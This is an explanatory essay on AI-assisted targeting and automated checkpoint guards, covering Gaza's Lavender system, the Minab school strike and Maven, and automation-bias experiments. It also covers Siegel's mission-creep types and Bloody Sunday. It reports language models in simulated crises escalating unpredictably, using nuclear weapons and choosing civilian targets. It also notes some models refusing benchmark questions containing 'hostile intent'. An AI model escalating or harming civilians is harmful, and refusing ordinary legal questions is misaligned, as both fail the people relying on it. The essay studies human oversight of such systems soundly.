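Accounts from the war in Gaza suggest how brief human approval of a strike can become. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants and a related one, the Gospel, to recommend buildings as targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew from a sample check that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

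The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. The officers gave a conflicting account of how much checking took place, and outsiders can't resolve the conflict without records of individual decisions. Part of the dispute may be about terms, since a score that the database gives a person looks much like a recommendation to whoever has to act on it.

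If the officers are right, a human was in the loop for every strike but could give it little scrutiny in 20 seconds. However, the officers were choosing people to bomb in a war, whereas a patrol can at least look at the person it was sent to find.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times and based largely on unnamed officials. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

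The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall went up between the school and the compound some time from 2013 to 2016, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

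Before the war, staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, is the main command software in this war. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images, drone video and radar. It also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school became a recommended target for the first day. Staff did work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

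Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, which may well be correct under its contract. After the strike, though, the company added a function to Maven that re-checks intelligence for signs that a target should be disqualified. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

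An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former officers and others who say analysts missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school. The compound was probably on a target list the US had built over decades. AI might have prevented the strike, since a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This mostly fits Bloomberg's account. People made the original mistake, and others then assumed the software would have noticed it.

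Several human checks failed too. Three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. It is unclear from Bloomberg's report whether a review would have caught the error. A team that maps the civilians around a target would have had a good chance of noticing a football pitch, but one person could hardly have reviewed a thousand targets.

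Nothing so far shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school in Minab, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when. Reports disagree about the role of Anthropic's Claude in Maven. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Military Times says that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports establishes what part, if any, Claude played in the strike on the school.

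The Pentagon's report might settle some of this, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Even a full report would depend on what the military recorded. In March a spokesperson for the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). UN investigators did not need to resolve the question of AI to find reasonable grounds to conclude that the school strike was a war crime. They also said that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

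A missile strike on a fixed building differs greatly from a patrol, so any lesson for guards is an inference. The most likely parallel is an outdated label in a database. For example, a militia may once have stored rifles in a house near the checkpoint where a family now lives. If nobody corrects the database, every alert from that street will rank higher, and soldiers will go to the door expecting armed men. Those soldiers can notice the error if their orders give them time to knock, whereas the missile crews at Minab could not have seen the mistake in a set of coordinates.

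The same pressure for speed could take that time away. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A police force that judged its software by the number of patrols it sent out would make a similar mistake.

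### Language models in simulated crises

Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning and perhaps to suggest strategies, according to Albergotti's sources. Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises, though the models acted for governments rather than patrols. In a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games.

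These results are alarming, but 21 games is a small sample, and the scenario and the list of permitted moves strongly affect what a model does. Neither study shows how human officers would have played the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. Particular actions are what matter on a patrol, and none of these games tested whether a model would send four armed soldiers down an alley because of two loud bangs.

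## Can a machine, or its supervisor, tell a threat from a bystander?

An engineer has to turn the words of an order into measurements before an automated guard can follow it. At the hypothetical checkpoint, they could at least turn "quickly" into a speed. But the captain also tells his soldiers to fire only at someone who shows hostile intent. The soldiers can ask him what he means, but the gun needs a target profile and a rule for deciding when a person matches it.

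### From an order to a score

The simplest rule adds up points. Suppose the engineer gives 25 points for moving towards the line faster than three metres per second, 30 for not stopping within four seconds of the warning, 15 for bulky clothing and 10 for an object in the hand. The software raises an alarm at 70. A man jogging home in a heavy coat, with a phone in his hand and headphones that stop him hearing the warning, scores 80. Without the coat he would score 65, and the software would not raise an alarm.

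Most current software learns its own weights from thousands of examples. This usually works better, but nobody can then point to the line of code that made a man's coat count as a sign of threat. Someone still has to choose the threshold for flagging a person as a threat. Lowering it catches more attackers but also flags more bystanders. The threshold therefore determines how many innocent people the unit will risk hurting to stop one attacker, and the captain should at least know what it is set to.

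Several words in an ordinary order have no good measurement at all.

| Words in the order | What sensors can measure | Who the measurement gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches quickly | Speed towards the line | Children late for school |
| Ignores a warning | Still moving after four seconds | Deaf people, drivers with the radio on |
| Carries a weapon | An outline like a rifle's | A man with a crutch |
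| Surrenders | Both hands up, no movement | A wounded man who can't lift one arm |
| Shows hostile intent | Nothing directly | Anyone frightened, drunk or lost |

Hostile intent is the hardest to recognize, because sensors can only record what someone has done so far, and a bomber and a lost driver may do the same things until the last few seconds. Surrender is also hard to judge from behavior. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, fears that autonomous weapons can't distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to give up, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. People surrender by shouting, waving a shirt or lying down, and someone who wants to fake it can copy any gesture the system is set to recognize.

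Soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. To build this rule into software, a programmer has to express that doubt as a number, and the law does not specify one. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states substitute probabilities for legal judgement. Software can also be overconfident. A camera system trained only on images of rifles and umbrellas may classify a cello case as one or the other with high confidence.

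### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could hold their fire longer than soldiers. In the late 2000s, he and his colleagues proposed an early way to build legal limits into a weapon. Their design, an "ethical governor" named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself.

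1. The robot proposes to attack a target.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking protected sites. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, taken from the mission orders and the rules of engagement, that requires the attack. Without one, the weapon stays locked.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings from each available weapon and firing position, then picks the least harmful option that would still work. If even that option would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.

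Arkin's team ran a prototype of the governor in simulation. One scenario imitated an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. US forces held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery, and the governor also held fire in the simulation.

The design's merits are that the weapon does not fire unless the software finds a reason to, and that a lawyer can read the list of constraints, which nobody can do with most software that learns from examples. But the governor depends on outside information for the hardest part, which is telling fighters from civilians and recognizing protected places such as cemeteries. In a simulation, researchers can supply that information. At a checkpoint, a rule against shooting civilians is useless if the camera system has already labelled the jogger an attacker. A governor for police work would also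 have to check that a threat was imminent and that nothing milder would stop it, and both tests use terms that are hard to code.

### Could a language model read the order instead?

A large language model seems to avoid this translation, because it can read the captain's order in plain words. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the American law-of-war manual, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, got about 95 per cent right. Both are now old, and current models would probably do at least as well.

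The questions test whether a model can identify the rule. One asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and one of its three answer options is that such civilians have no protection in any circumstances. The material is basic enough for a recruit to learn in an afternoon. Some models refused to answer questions containing phrases such as "hostile intent". Johns and colleagues count this as a failure, since a planner who needs an answer gets none. In software that can fire a gun, a refusal is a fairly safe failure, provided the system holds fire when it gets no answer.

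Applying the rules is harder. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models' decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. In cases where a legal limit applied, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, stayed within the law 92 per cent of the time, and a small Llama model 31 per cent. Small models matter for a guard post because a gun with an unreliable data link might have to run a model that fits on its own computer. Every model also made worse decisions in towns than in open country. Claude's decision-quality score fell from 0.94 to 0.80, and the small Llama model's from 0.33 to 0.11.

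Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly broke the law because they failed to notice that a legal limit applied. That makes sense, since a school the text doesn't mention is easy to overlook. The exact scores are less useful for three other reasons. Language models marked the answers using checklists from legal experts, and all three markers were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues ran the tests in early 2026, when the small Llama model was already more than a year old. Each model also received a written description of the scene, so it didn't have to recognise people or objects by sight.

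Knowing the rules may not predict behaviour. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated international crises with three models, and all three sometimes chose civilian targets. One was GPT-4o, which shared first place in the multiple-choice test. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. They were choosing targets for governments rather than guarding a road, so applying these results to a checkpoint is an inference. Even so, an army would be unwise to treat a high test score as evidence that a model will follow the rules.

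### 105 alarms and five attackers

Because attackers are rare, most alarms at a checkpoint will be false, and the detector's error rate decides how large that majority is. Suppose 10,000 people approach a checkpoint over a few months, and five of them are hostile. The detector catches 99 per cent of hostile people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The share of alarms that are real is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

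(5 × 0.99) ÷ (5 × 0.99 + 9,995 × 0.01) = 4.95 ÷ 104.9 = 4.7 per cent

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | about 5 | about 5 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 |
| All alarms | about 105 | about 15 |
| Share that are real | 1 in 21 | 1 in 3 |

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a loudspeaker tells people to stop, a hundred innocent people hear an annoying noise. If a soldier questions each of them for five minutes, together they lose about eight hours. That seems justified if it catches five attackers, but the false alarms may not be spread evenly. A man whose limp confuses the software could lose five minutes every morning. If the gun fires at every alarm, it kills a hundred innocent people along with the five attackers. With the better detector, it still kills ten innocent people, which no police force could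 defend.

A warning can also work as a second test. If 90 of the hundred innocent people stop when told to and all five attackers keep going, five of the remaining 15 people are hostile. The warning improves the odds as much as cutting the detector's false alarms to a tenth would. The ten innocent people who keep walking are likely to be deaf, foreign or wearing headphones, so any remaining risk falls mostly on them.

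If five in every 10,000 people who approach are attackers, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 18,000 harmless people for nine alarms in ten to be real. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, testers would need about 54,000 harmless approaches without a false alarm. To be equally confident that the detector catches 99 per cent of attackers, they would need about 300 attacks without a miss, which would take about 600,000 approaches. Nobody would want to wait for that many real attacks, so testers use actors, but actors may not walk like attackers who expect to die.

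Tests with actors can also mislead by including too many attackers. If half the people in a trial are playing attackers, the detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of bystanders will be right in 99 of every 100 alarms. On the street, where attackers are much rarer, 20 of every 21 alarms from the same detector are false.

### How well did soldiers do in Iraq?

A machine's mistakes should be compared with those of the people it would replace. American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq had good reason to be afraid, because bombers drove cars at them, but they also shot many drivers who were not bombers. In 2010 WikiLeaks published the US military's field reports from 2004 to 2009. Journalists counted about 680 civilians and about 120 insurgents whom troops had killed in "escalation of force" incidents, mostly at checkpoints and near convoys. Soldiers wrote the reports, so the count probably misses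 some deaths and mislabels others.

In one of the best-known cases, soldiers near Baghdad airport killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was bringing home a freed hostage, on 4 March 2005. American investigators estimated that his car was travelling at about 80 kilometres an hour. Italian investigators put it at 40 to 50, and complained that no signs had warned the driver. An inexpensive radar that recorded its readings would have settled the speed, and there seems to be no good reason not to have one at every barrier.

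American commanders then changed the procedures. Units received warning signs in Arabic, cones, spike strips, and lights and lasers to catch a driver's attention from a distance. In 2006 Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who ran daily operations in Iraq, required investigations when these shootings hurt someone. American officers told reporters that year that troops had killed about one Iraqi civilian a day in such incidents in 2005, and about one a week by mid-2006. The changes were not tested in an experiment, and part of the decline may have come from drivers who had learned to stay well away from Americans. But the decline was large, and soldiers were presumably not much braver than before, so the new procedures probably helped.

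These deaths were a disgrace, yet they also suggest that a machine would struggle to make fewer errors than soldiers did. Nobody knows how many vehicles passed American troops safely in those six years. Ten million is probably too low an estimate, since it would mean fewer than 5,000 a day in the whole country. Even at that figure, a gun that fired on every alarm and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless vehicles would have fired on about 10,000 of them. Frightened soldiers killed about 680 civilians. No automated gun guarded those roads, so the comparison is an inference, but it shows that one error in a thousand is far too many for lethal force.

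### Would a gun without fear do better?

Arkin's case for armed robots starts from how badly people behave in war. He points to a US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Fear and anger make people shoot too early. They also make people fit each new fact into the story they already believe, which Arkin calls scenario fulfilment. He does not claim that current machines are ready, and he has supported a moratorium on using them until they can do better than soldiers.

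He is right that frightened soldiers kill civilians. But signs and cones seem to have prevented many of the deaths in Iraq, which suggests that soldiers also lacked time and information. An autonomous gun with a poor camera would lack them too, even though it feels no fear. It would wait longer before firing only if somebody programmed it to, and the people who set the threshold for firing can still be afraid. After a bombing, a shaken commander could lower that threshold on every gun in the city in an afternoon. He could frighten his soldiers just as quickly, but some of them would still hesitate to fire.

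### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Software apparently chose the target in the July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drone flew towards the station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Some parts of the investigators' case that the drone was autonomous are much stronger than others.

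- The recovered drones had no antennas, and the group of about six that attacked that day sent no radio signals. This suggests that nobody was steering by radio. But a drone without an antenna might simply follow a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.
- Each carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The computer is powerful enough to recognise objects, but students and start-ups buy it for all sorts of purposes.
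- Ukrainian officials say the computer was unencrypted and held terrain pictures for navigation, along with code that showed which objects the drone should recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. This is the best evidence for autonomous targeting, and the public has only their account of it.

The reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the reporters' article. The conclusion about that drone is plausible because it flew in the same campaign, but an outsider cannot check it.

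Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are probably the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Whether a human was in the loop depends on which decision is meant, because people chose the petrol station and the software probably chose the tank. It could be argued that the operators had already selected a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

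If the investigators are right, the drone was looking for a propane tank and hit a wall on the way, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have saved Bubynets. Nothing in the evidence suggests that it mistook civilians for soldiers. As far as anyone has reported, the profile described only things to attack, so the drone may not have registered the people nearby. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming at pumps and tanks at petrol stations in these tests, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, the worst decision was to target petrol stations, and people made it before take-off.

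Kramer also relays an argument for putting more AI into weapons because a drone, unlike an unguided shell, can look before it strikes. That is a reasonable point about artillery, but at a checkpoint the alternative to an automated gun is a soldier, who can also look.

### Crews who trusted the Patriot

A supervisor who should catch a machine's errors can fail to do so. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system. If they had waited,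 the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

Ten days later, another American Patriot crew killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Base rates also mattered here. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles. With so many friendly aircraft visible to so many radars, even very rare mistakes were likely to kill someone. The board also found that crews ran the system largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack that never came. It recommended more human control.

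These failures of supervision over a military machine were observed, but applying their lesson to a gate guard is an inference. As in the skies over Kuwait, nearly everyone approaching a gate is harmless. However, a guard can often see the person and usually has more than a minute to decide.

People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. This mistake is called algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. The opposite is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

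### What experiments on supervisors found

In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked civilian participants to decide whether to fire in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember which mark one of the pictures had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random before they made a final decision about whether to fire. Although participants had been told that the robot could be wrong, when it disagreed they changed their answer 58 per cent of the time with a robot in the room and 67 per cent of the time online. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

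The participants could not look at the picture again, and someone who half remembers an image has good reason to listen to a second opinion. The study is strong evidence about supervisors who can't check the machine's output, but weaker evidence about those who can.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the autonomous weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice that they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Giving military supervisors a one-hour course on AI might therefore make them worse at their job by leading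 them to trust the system too much.

In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI's advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. Counting only trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

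The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Each question had only two possible answers, so many of the public were more or less guessing and had little to lose by taking advice. However, the gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill does not seem to explain all of it.

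Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This figure is probably too high because it counts everyone who kept their first answer, and so seems to include cadets who were already correct and had nothing to change. The analysis has 516 trials, close to the 524 or so that 236 cadets would produce in five easy rounds with AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

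Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read in the instructions that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. This is sensible if the claim is true, but at a real guard post the claim may come from the company that sells the system.

The largest study with soldiers, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests that they distrust targeting software. It describes two experiments with a close copy of a real targeting system. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from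 human intelligence officers than from the software. He complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. Civilian research points the same way. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work than when paid volunteers judged something they had no stake in. But participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, and they don't have a commander who wants 50 more targets by morning. The officers who described 20-second approvals in Gaza said they worked under very different conditions. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence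 commanders had decided to accept, which would mean the problem there lay mainly in that threshold.

None of these experiments closely resembles a night shift at a checkpoint. The West Point test took about 12 minutes, while a guard may watch a screen for eight hours. The test also did not measure what people do when the machine misses an attacker and raises no alarm. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Supervisors may stop checking a system whose alarms are nearly all real, although they may also learn to ignore alarms if nearly all of them are false.

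In the aircraft experiments, people also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. At the checkpoint, the red box appears before the supervisor has made her own judgment. An army could instead show her the plain video for a few seconds, ask her what she sees, and only then add the box. This would take longer, but she would have the time if concrete blocks had slowed the traffic.

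## How did earlier security deployments outgrow their mandates?

Experiments on supervisors last minutes, but security deployments last months or years, and their tasks often change. The best-documented examples, from Northern Ireland, Somalia, Texas and New Orleans, all involved human troops, so applying them to automated guards requires inference. The sample is also skewed, since three of the four are famous because civilians died, and nobody keeps a list of deployments that completed their original task and ended.

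### Four ways a mission can change

Adam Siegel, the analyst who used the term "task accretion", published a fuller version of his scheme in 2000. NATO commanders in Bosnia had been ordering their troops to avoid mission creep without defining it, and Siegel thought the phrase covered four different things.

| Type | What happens | Siegel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Task accretion | Troops add tasks that they need to reach the original goal | Marines restored basic utilities in northern Iraq in 1991 so that Kurdish refugees would go home |
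| Mission shift | Troops take on tasks that expand the mission, although political leaders have not decided to expand it | A French general went to Srebrenica in 1993 and denounced the Serbian attacks, which created pressure for UN "safe havens" |
| Mission transition | Leaders change the goal gradually or unclearly, and the orders don't keep up | Possibly American policy in Somalia in 1993 |
| Mission leap | Leaders openly choose a very different mission | Emergency relief for Kurdish refugees in 1991 became, within days, an operation to take them home |

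People on the ground start accretion and shift, while their superiors start transition and leap. Siegel considered shift and transition the dangerous ones, because in both, soldiers are doing one thing while their political leaders want another. He regarded accretion and leap as unavoidable, since no plan foresees everything, and as less worrying, since somebody has made a conscious decision.

That ranking makes sense for a general who wants his orders to match his government's aims. It is less obviously right for the people who live where the troops are, because they may suffer just as much from a bad decision that a cabinet made openly.

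### Northern Ireland: from days to 38 years

In August 1969 the British government sent the army into Northern Ireland because the police could no longer handle the fighting between themselves and civilians. Most of the province's Protestants wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, most of its Catholics favoured a united Ireland, and many Catholics saw the police as agents of a Protestant government. Forces News' *Op Banner* describes the deployment as a "limited operation" to restore order and says that the government intended to withdraw the troops within days, but they stayed until July 2007.

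At first, many Catholics in Northern Ireland welcomed British soldiers as protection from Protestant mobs. Late in 1969 the army had only three infantry battalions there, according to *Operation Banner*, an internal Ministry of Defence analysis from 2006. By the summer of 1972 it had 28,000 soldiers. The ministry divides the campaign into phases of public disorder, insurgency, terrorism and a long winding down, but says these were never planned stages and were not necessarily obvious at the time.

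One early expansion began on 3 July 1970, when soldiers searched a house for weapons in the Lower Falls, a Catholic district of Belfast. A crowd stoned them as they left, a riot followed, and the IRA joined in with guns. Lieutenant General Ian Freeland, the army's commander in Northern Ireland, then ordered everyone in the district to stay indoors, and soldiers searched house after house for about a day and a half. They found around a hundred guns. They also killed four civilians, shooting three and running over the fourth with an armoured vehicle. The curfew ended when women from neighbouring streets walked in with bread and milk.

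Searching one house for guns was task accretion, since taking weapons off the streets helps to restore order. Confining several thousand people to their homes looks more like mission shift. Freeland seems to have made that decision himself, probably without clear legal power to do so. Although no minister had voted for an occupation, many residents afterwards saw the army as an occupying force.

Internment, by contrast, was a mission leap. In August 1971 Northern Ireland's government, with London's agreement, began imprisoning suspected terrorists without trial, and the army made the arrests. The Irish Story's *Today in Irish History, 9 August 1971* reports that soldiers arrested 342 of the 450 people on their list. All but two were Catholics and nationalists, and the other two were republican activists. None was a loyalist, although loyalists had armed groups too. Brian Faulkner, Northern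 Ireland's prime minister, said that "the ordinary law" could not deal quickly enough with the terrorist campaign.

Violence rose sharply after the arrests. In the first three days, gunfire killed ten people in the Ballymurphy district of Belfast. A coroner found in 2021 that all ten had been innocent and that soldiers had shot nine of them. The authorities went on interning people until 1975.

### Past the barriers on Bloody Sunday

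The army did its most notorious harm at a march against internment. The fullest account is *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* (Saville, Hoyt and Toohey, 2010), from a public inquiry by three judges. On 30 January 1972 many thousands of people marched through Londonderry in defiance of a ban on marches. The city's senior police officer had advised letting them through, but his superiors and the army decided to keep them out of the city centre with barriers. Saville and colleagues consider that decision reasonable in the circumstances.

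Major General Robert Ford, who commanded land forces in Northern Ireland, brought in a battalion of paratroopers to arrest anyone who rioted. The battalion had a reputation for excessive physical violence. Only Brigadier Patrick MacLellan, who ran the brigade responsible for the city, could order the arrests to begin.

Some of the marchers threw stones at the soldiers behind the barriers. At 3.55 p.m. Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford, who led the paratroopers, asked to send one company through Barrier 14. MacLellan waited for the peaceful marchers to move away from the rioters. At 4.07 he agreed, but allowed only one company through that barrier and ordered it not to chase people down Rossville Street, where the peaceful marchers had gone.

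During those twelve minutes, the rioting had begun to die down. Wilford sent the company he had permission to send, but he also sent Support Company in vehicles through Barrier 12 without permission. Its leading vehicles drove down Rossville Street into the Bogside, an IRA-dominated district, and one stopped about 230 yards beyond the barrier. Wilford did not tell MacLellan, who might well have called off the whole operation. He also did not tell Support Company's commander about the ban on chasing people. Saville and colleagues conclude that Wilford either deliberately disobeyed a clear order or failed, for no good reason, to understand it. They think he also wanted to show the local troops that the way to deal with rioters was to go after them.

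His soldiers had not been able to see the riot at the barriers, so they could not tell a rioter from a marcher. They also believed they had entered a place where gunmen might attack at any moment. Soon after they got out of their vehicles, a lieutenant fired without justification over the heads of a crowd in an alley, and other soldiers probably mistook his shots for an attack or a response to one. The soldiers shot all the civilian casualties within about ten minutes of the vehicles entering the Bogside, and the company fired more than 100 rounds there.

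On Bloody Sunday in 1972, British soldiers killed thirteen people and injured a similar number, none of whom was posing a threat of death or serious injury. The soldiers gave no warnings before these shootings, although their Yellow Cards, which set the rules for opening fire, generally required them. Some soldiers probably believed that they were under attack. Others, according to Saville and colleagues, either knew that nobody in front of them was a threat or did not care. Support Company had been sent in to arrest rioters, but it made only six arrests in the area where it first deployed.

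The other company of paratroopers, which had gone through Barrier 14 on foot, also ended up in the Bogside and did not fire a shot. It belonged to the same battalion and had the same orders on opening fire. The comparison is imperfect because it arrived slightly later and in a different spot, but it suggests that how Support Company went in mattered as well as the kind of soldiers it had.

Families of the dead had argued that ministers and generals planned the killings or foresaw them. Ford had given them some grounds for suspicion by writing, earlier that month, that the minimum force needed against the city's young rioters might be to shoot selected ringleaders after warnings. Saville and colleagues were surprised that so senior an officer would consider this, but they found no sign that anyone had adopted the idea or planned to kill. They put the immediate responsibility on the soldiers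 who fired. They blamed Wilford for sending the soldiers in, but not for failing to predict that they would shoot without justification.

Siegel designed his scheme for political aims and whole campaigns, so it fits the events of a single afternoon only loosely. Mission shift is still the closest match, because an officer at the scene turned an arrest operation near a barrier into an advance through hostile territory while his superior believed the smaller operation was under way.

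Saville and colleagues write that the killings strengthened the Provisional IRA and worsened the conflict for years. Two months after the killings, the British government suspended Northern Ireland's government and took over its powers. That July the army launched its largest operation of the campaign, to retake districts like the Bogside. From the late 1970s the police and locally recruited soldiers took back more of the security work. The deployment ended only after ceasefires, a peace agreement in 1998 and nine more years of gradual withdrawal.

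### Somalia: an expansion by vote

In Northern Ireland, officers took some of the most harmful steps by exceeding their instructions or making up new ones, whereas Security Council resolutions set out most of the mandate's expansion in Somalia.

| Date | Decision | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1992 | Security Council, Resolution 794 | Make it safe to deliver relief |
| 26 March 1993 | Security Council, Resolution 814 | Disarm the factions and help to rebuild the country's institutions |
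| 6 June 1993 | Security Council, Resolution 837 | Arrest those responsible for killing peacekeepers |
| August 1993 | President Bill Clinton | Send special forces to capture Mohamed Farrah Aidid and his lieutenants |
| 7 October 1993 | Clinton | Leave by 31 March 1994 |

The first task went fairly well. Militias had been looting food during a famine, but convoys got through once a large American-led force arrived in December 1992. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, also wanted the force to disarm the militias. The Americans mostly declined, saying that was not their mission.

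The UN therefore gave the larger task of disarmament to its own peacekeepers, who took over in May 1993 with fewer troops and a much smaller American contingent. On 5 June Pakistani peacekeepers went to inspect a weapons store at Aidid's radio station, and gunmen killed 24 of them that day. Within a day, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible. The resolution did not name Aidid, but the UN's envoy soon offered a reward for him.

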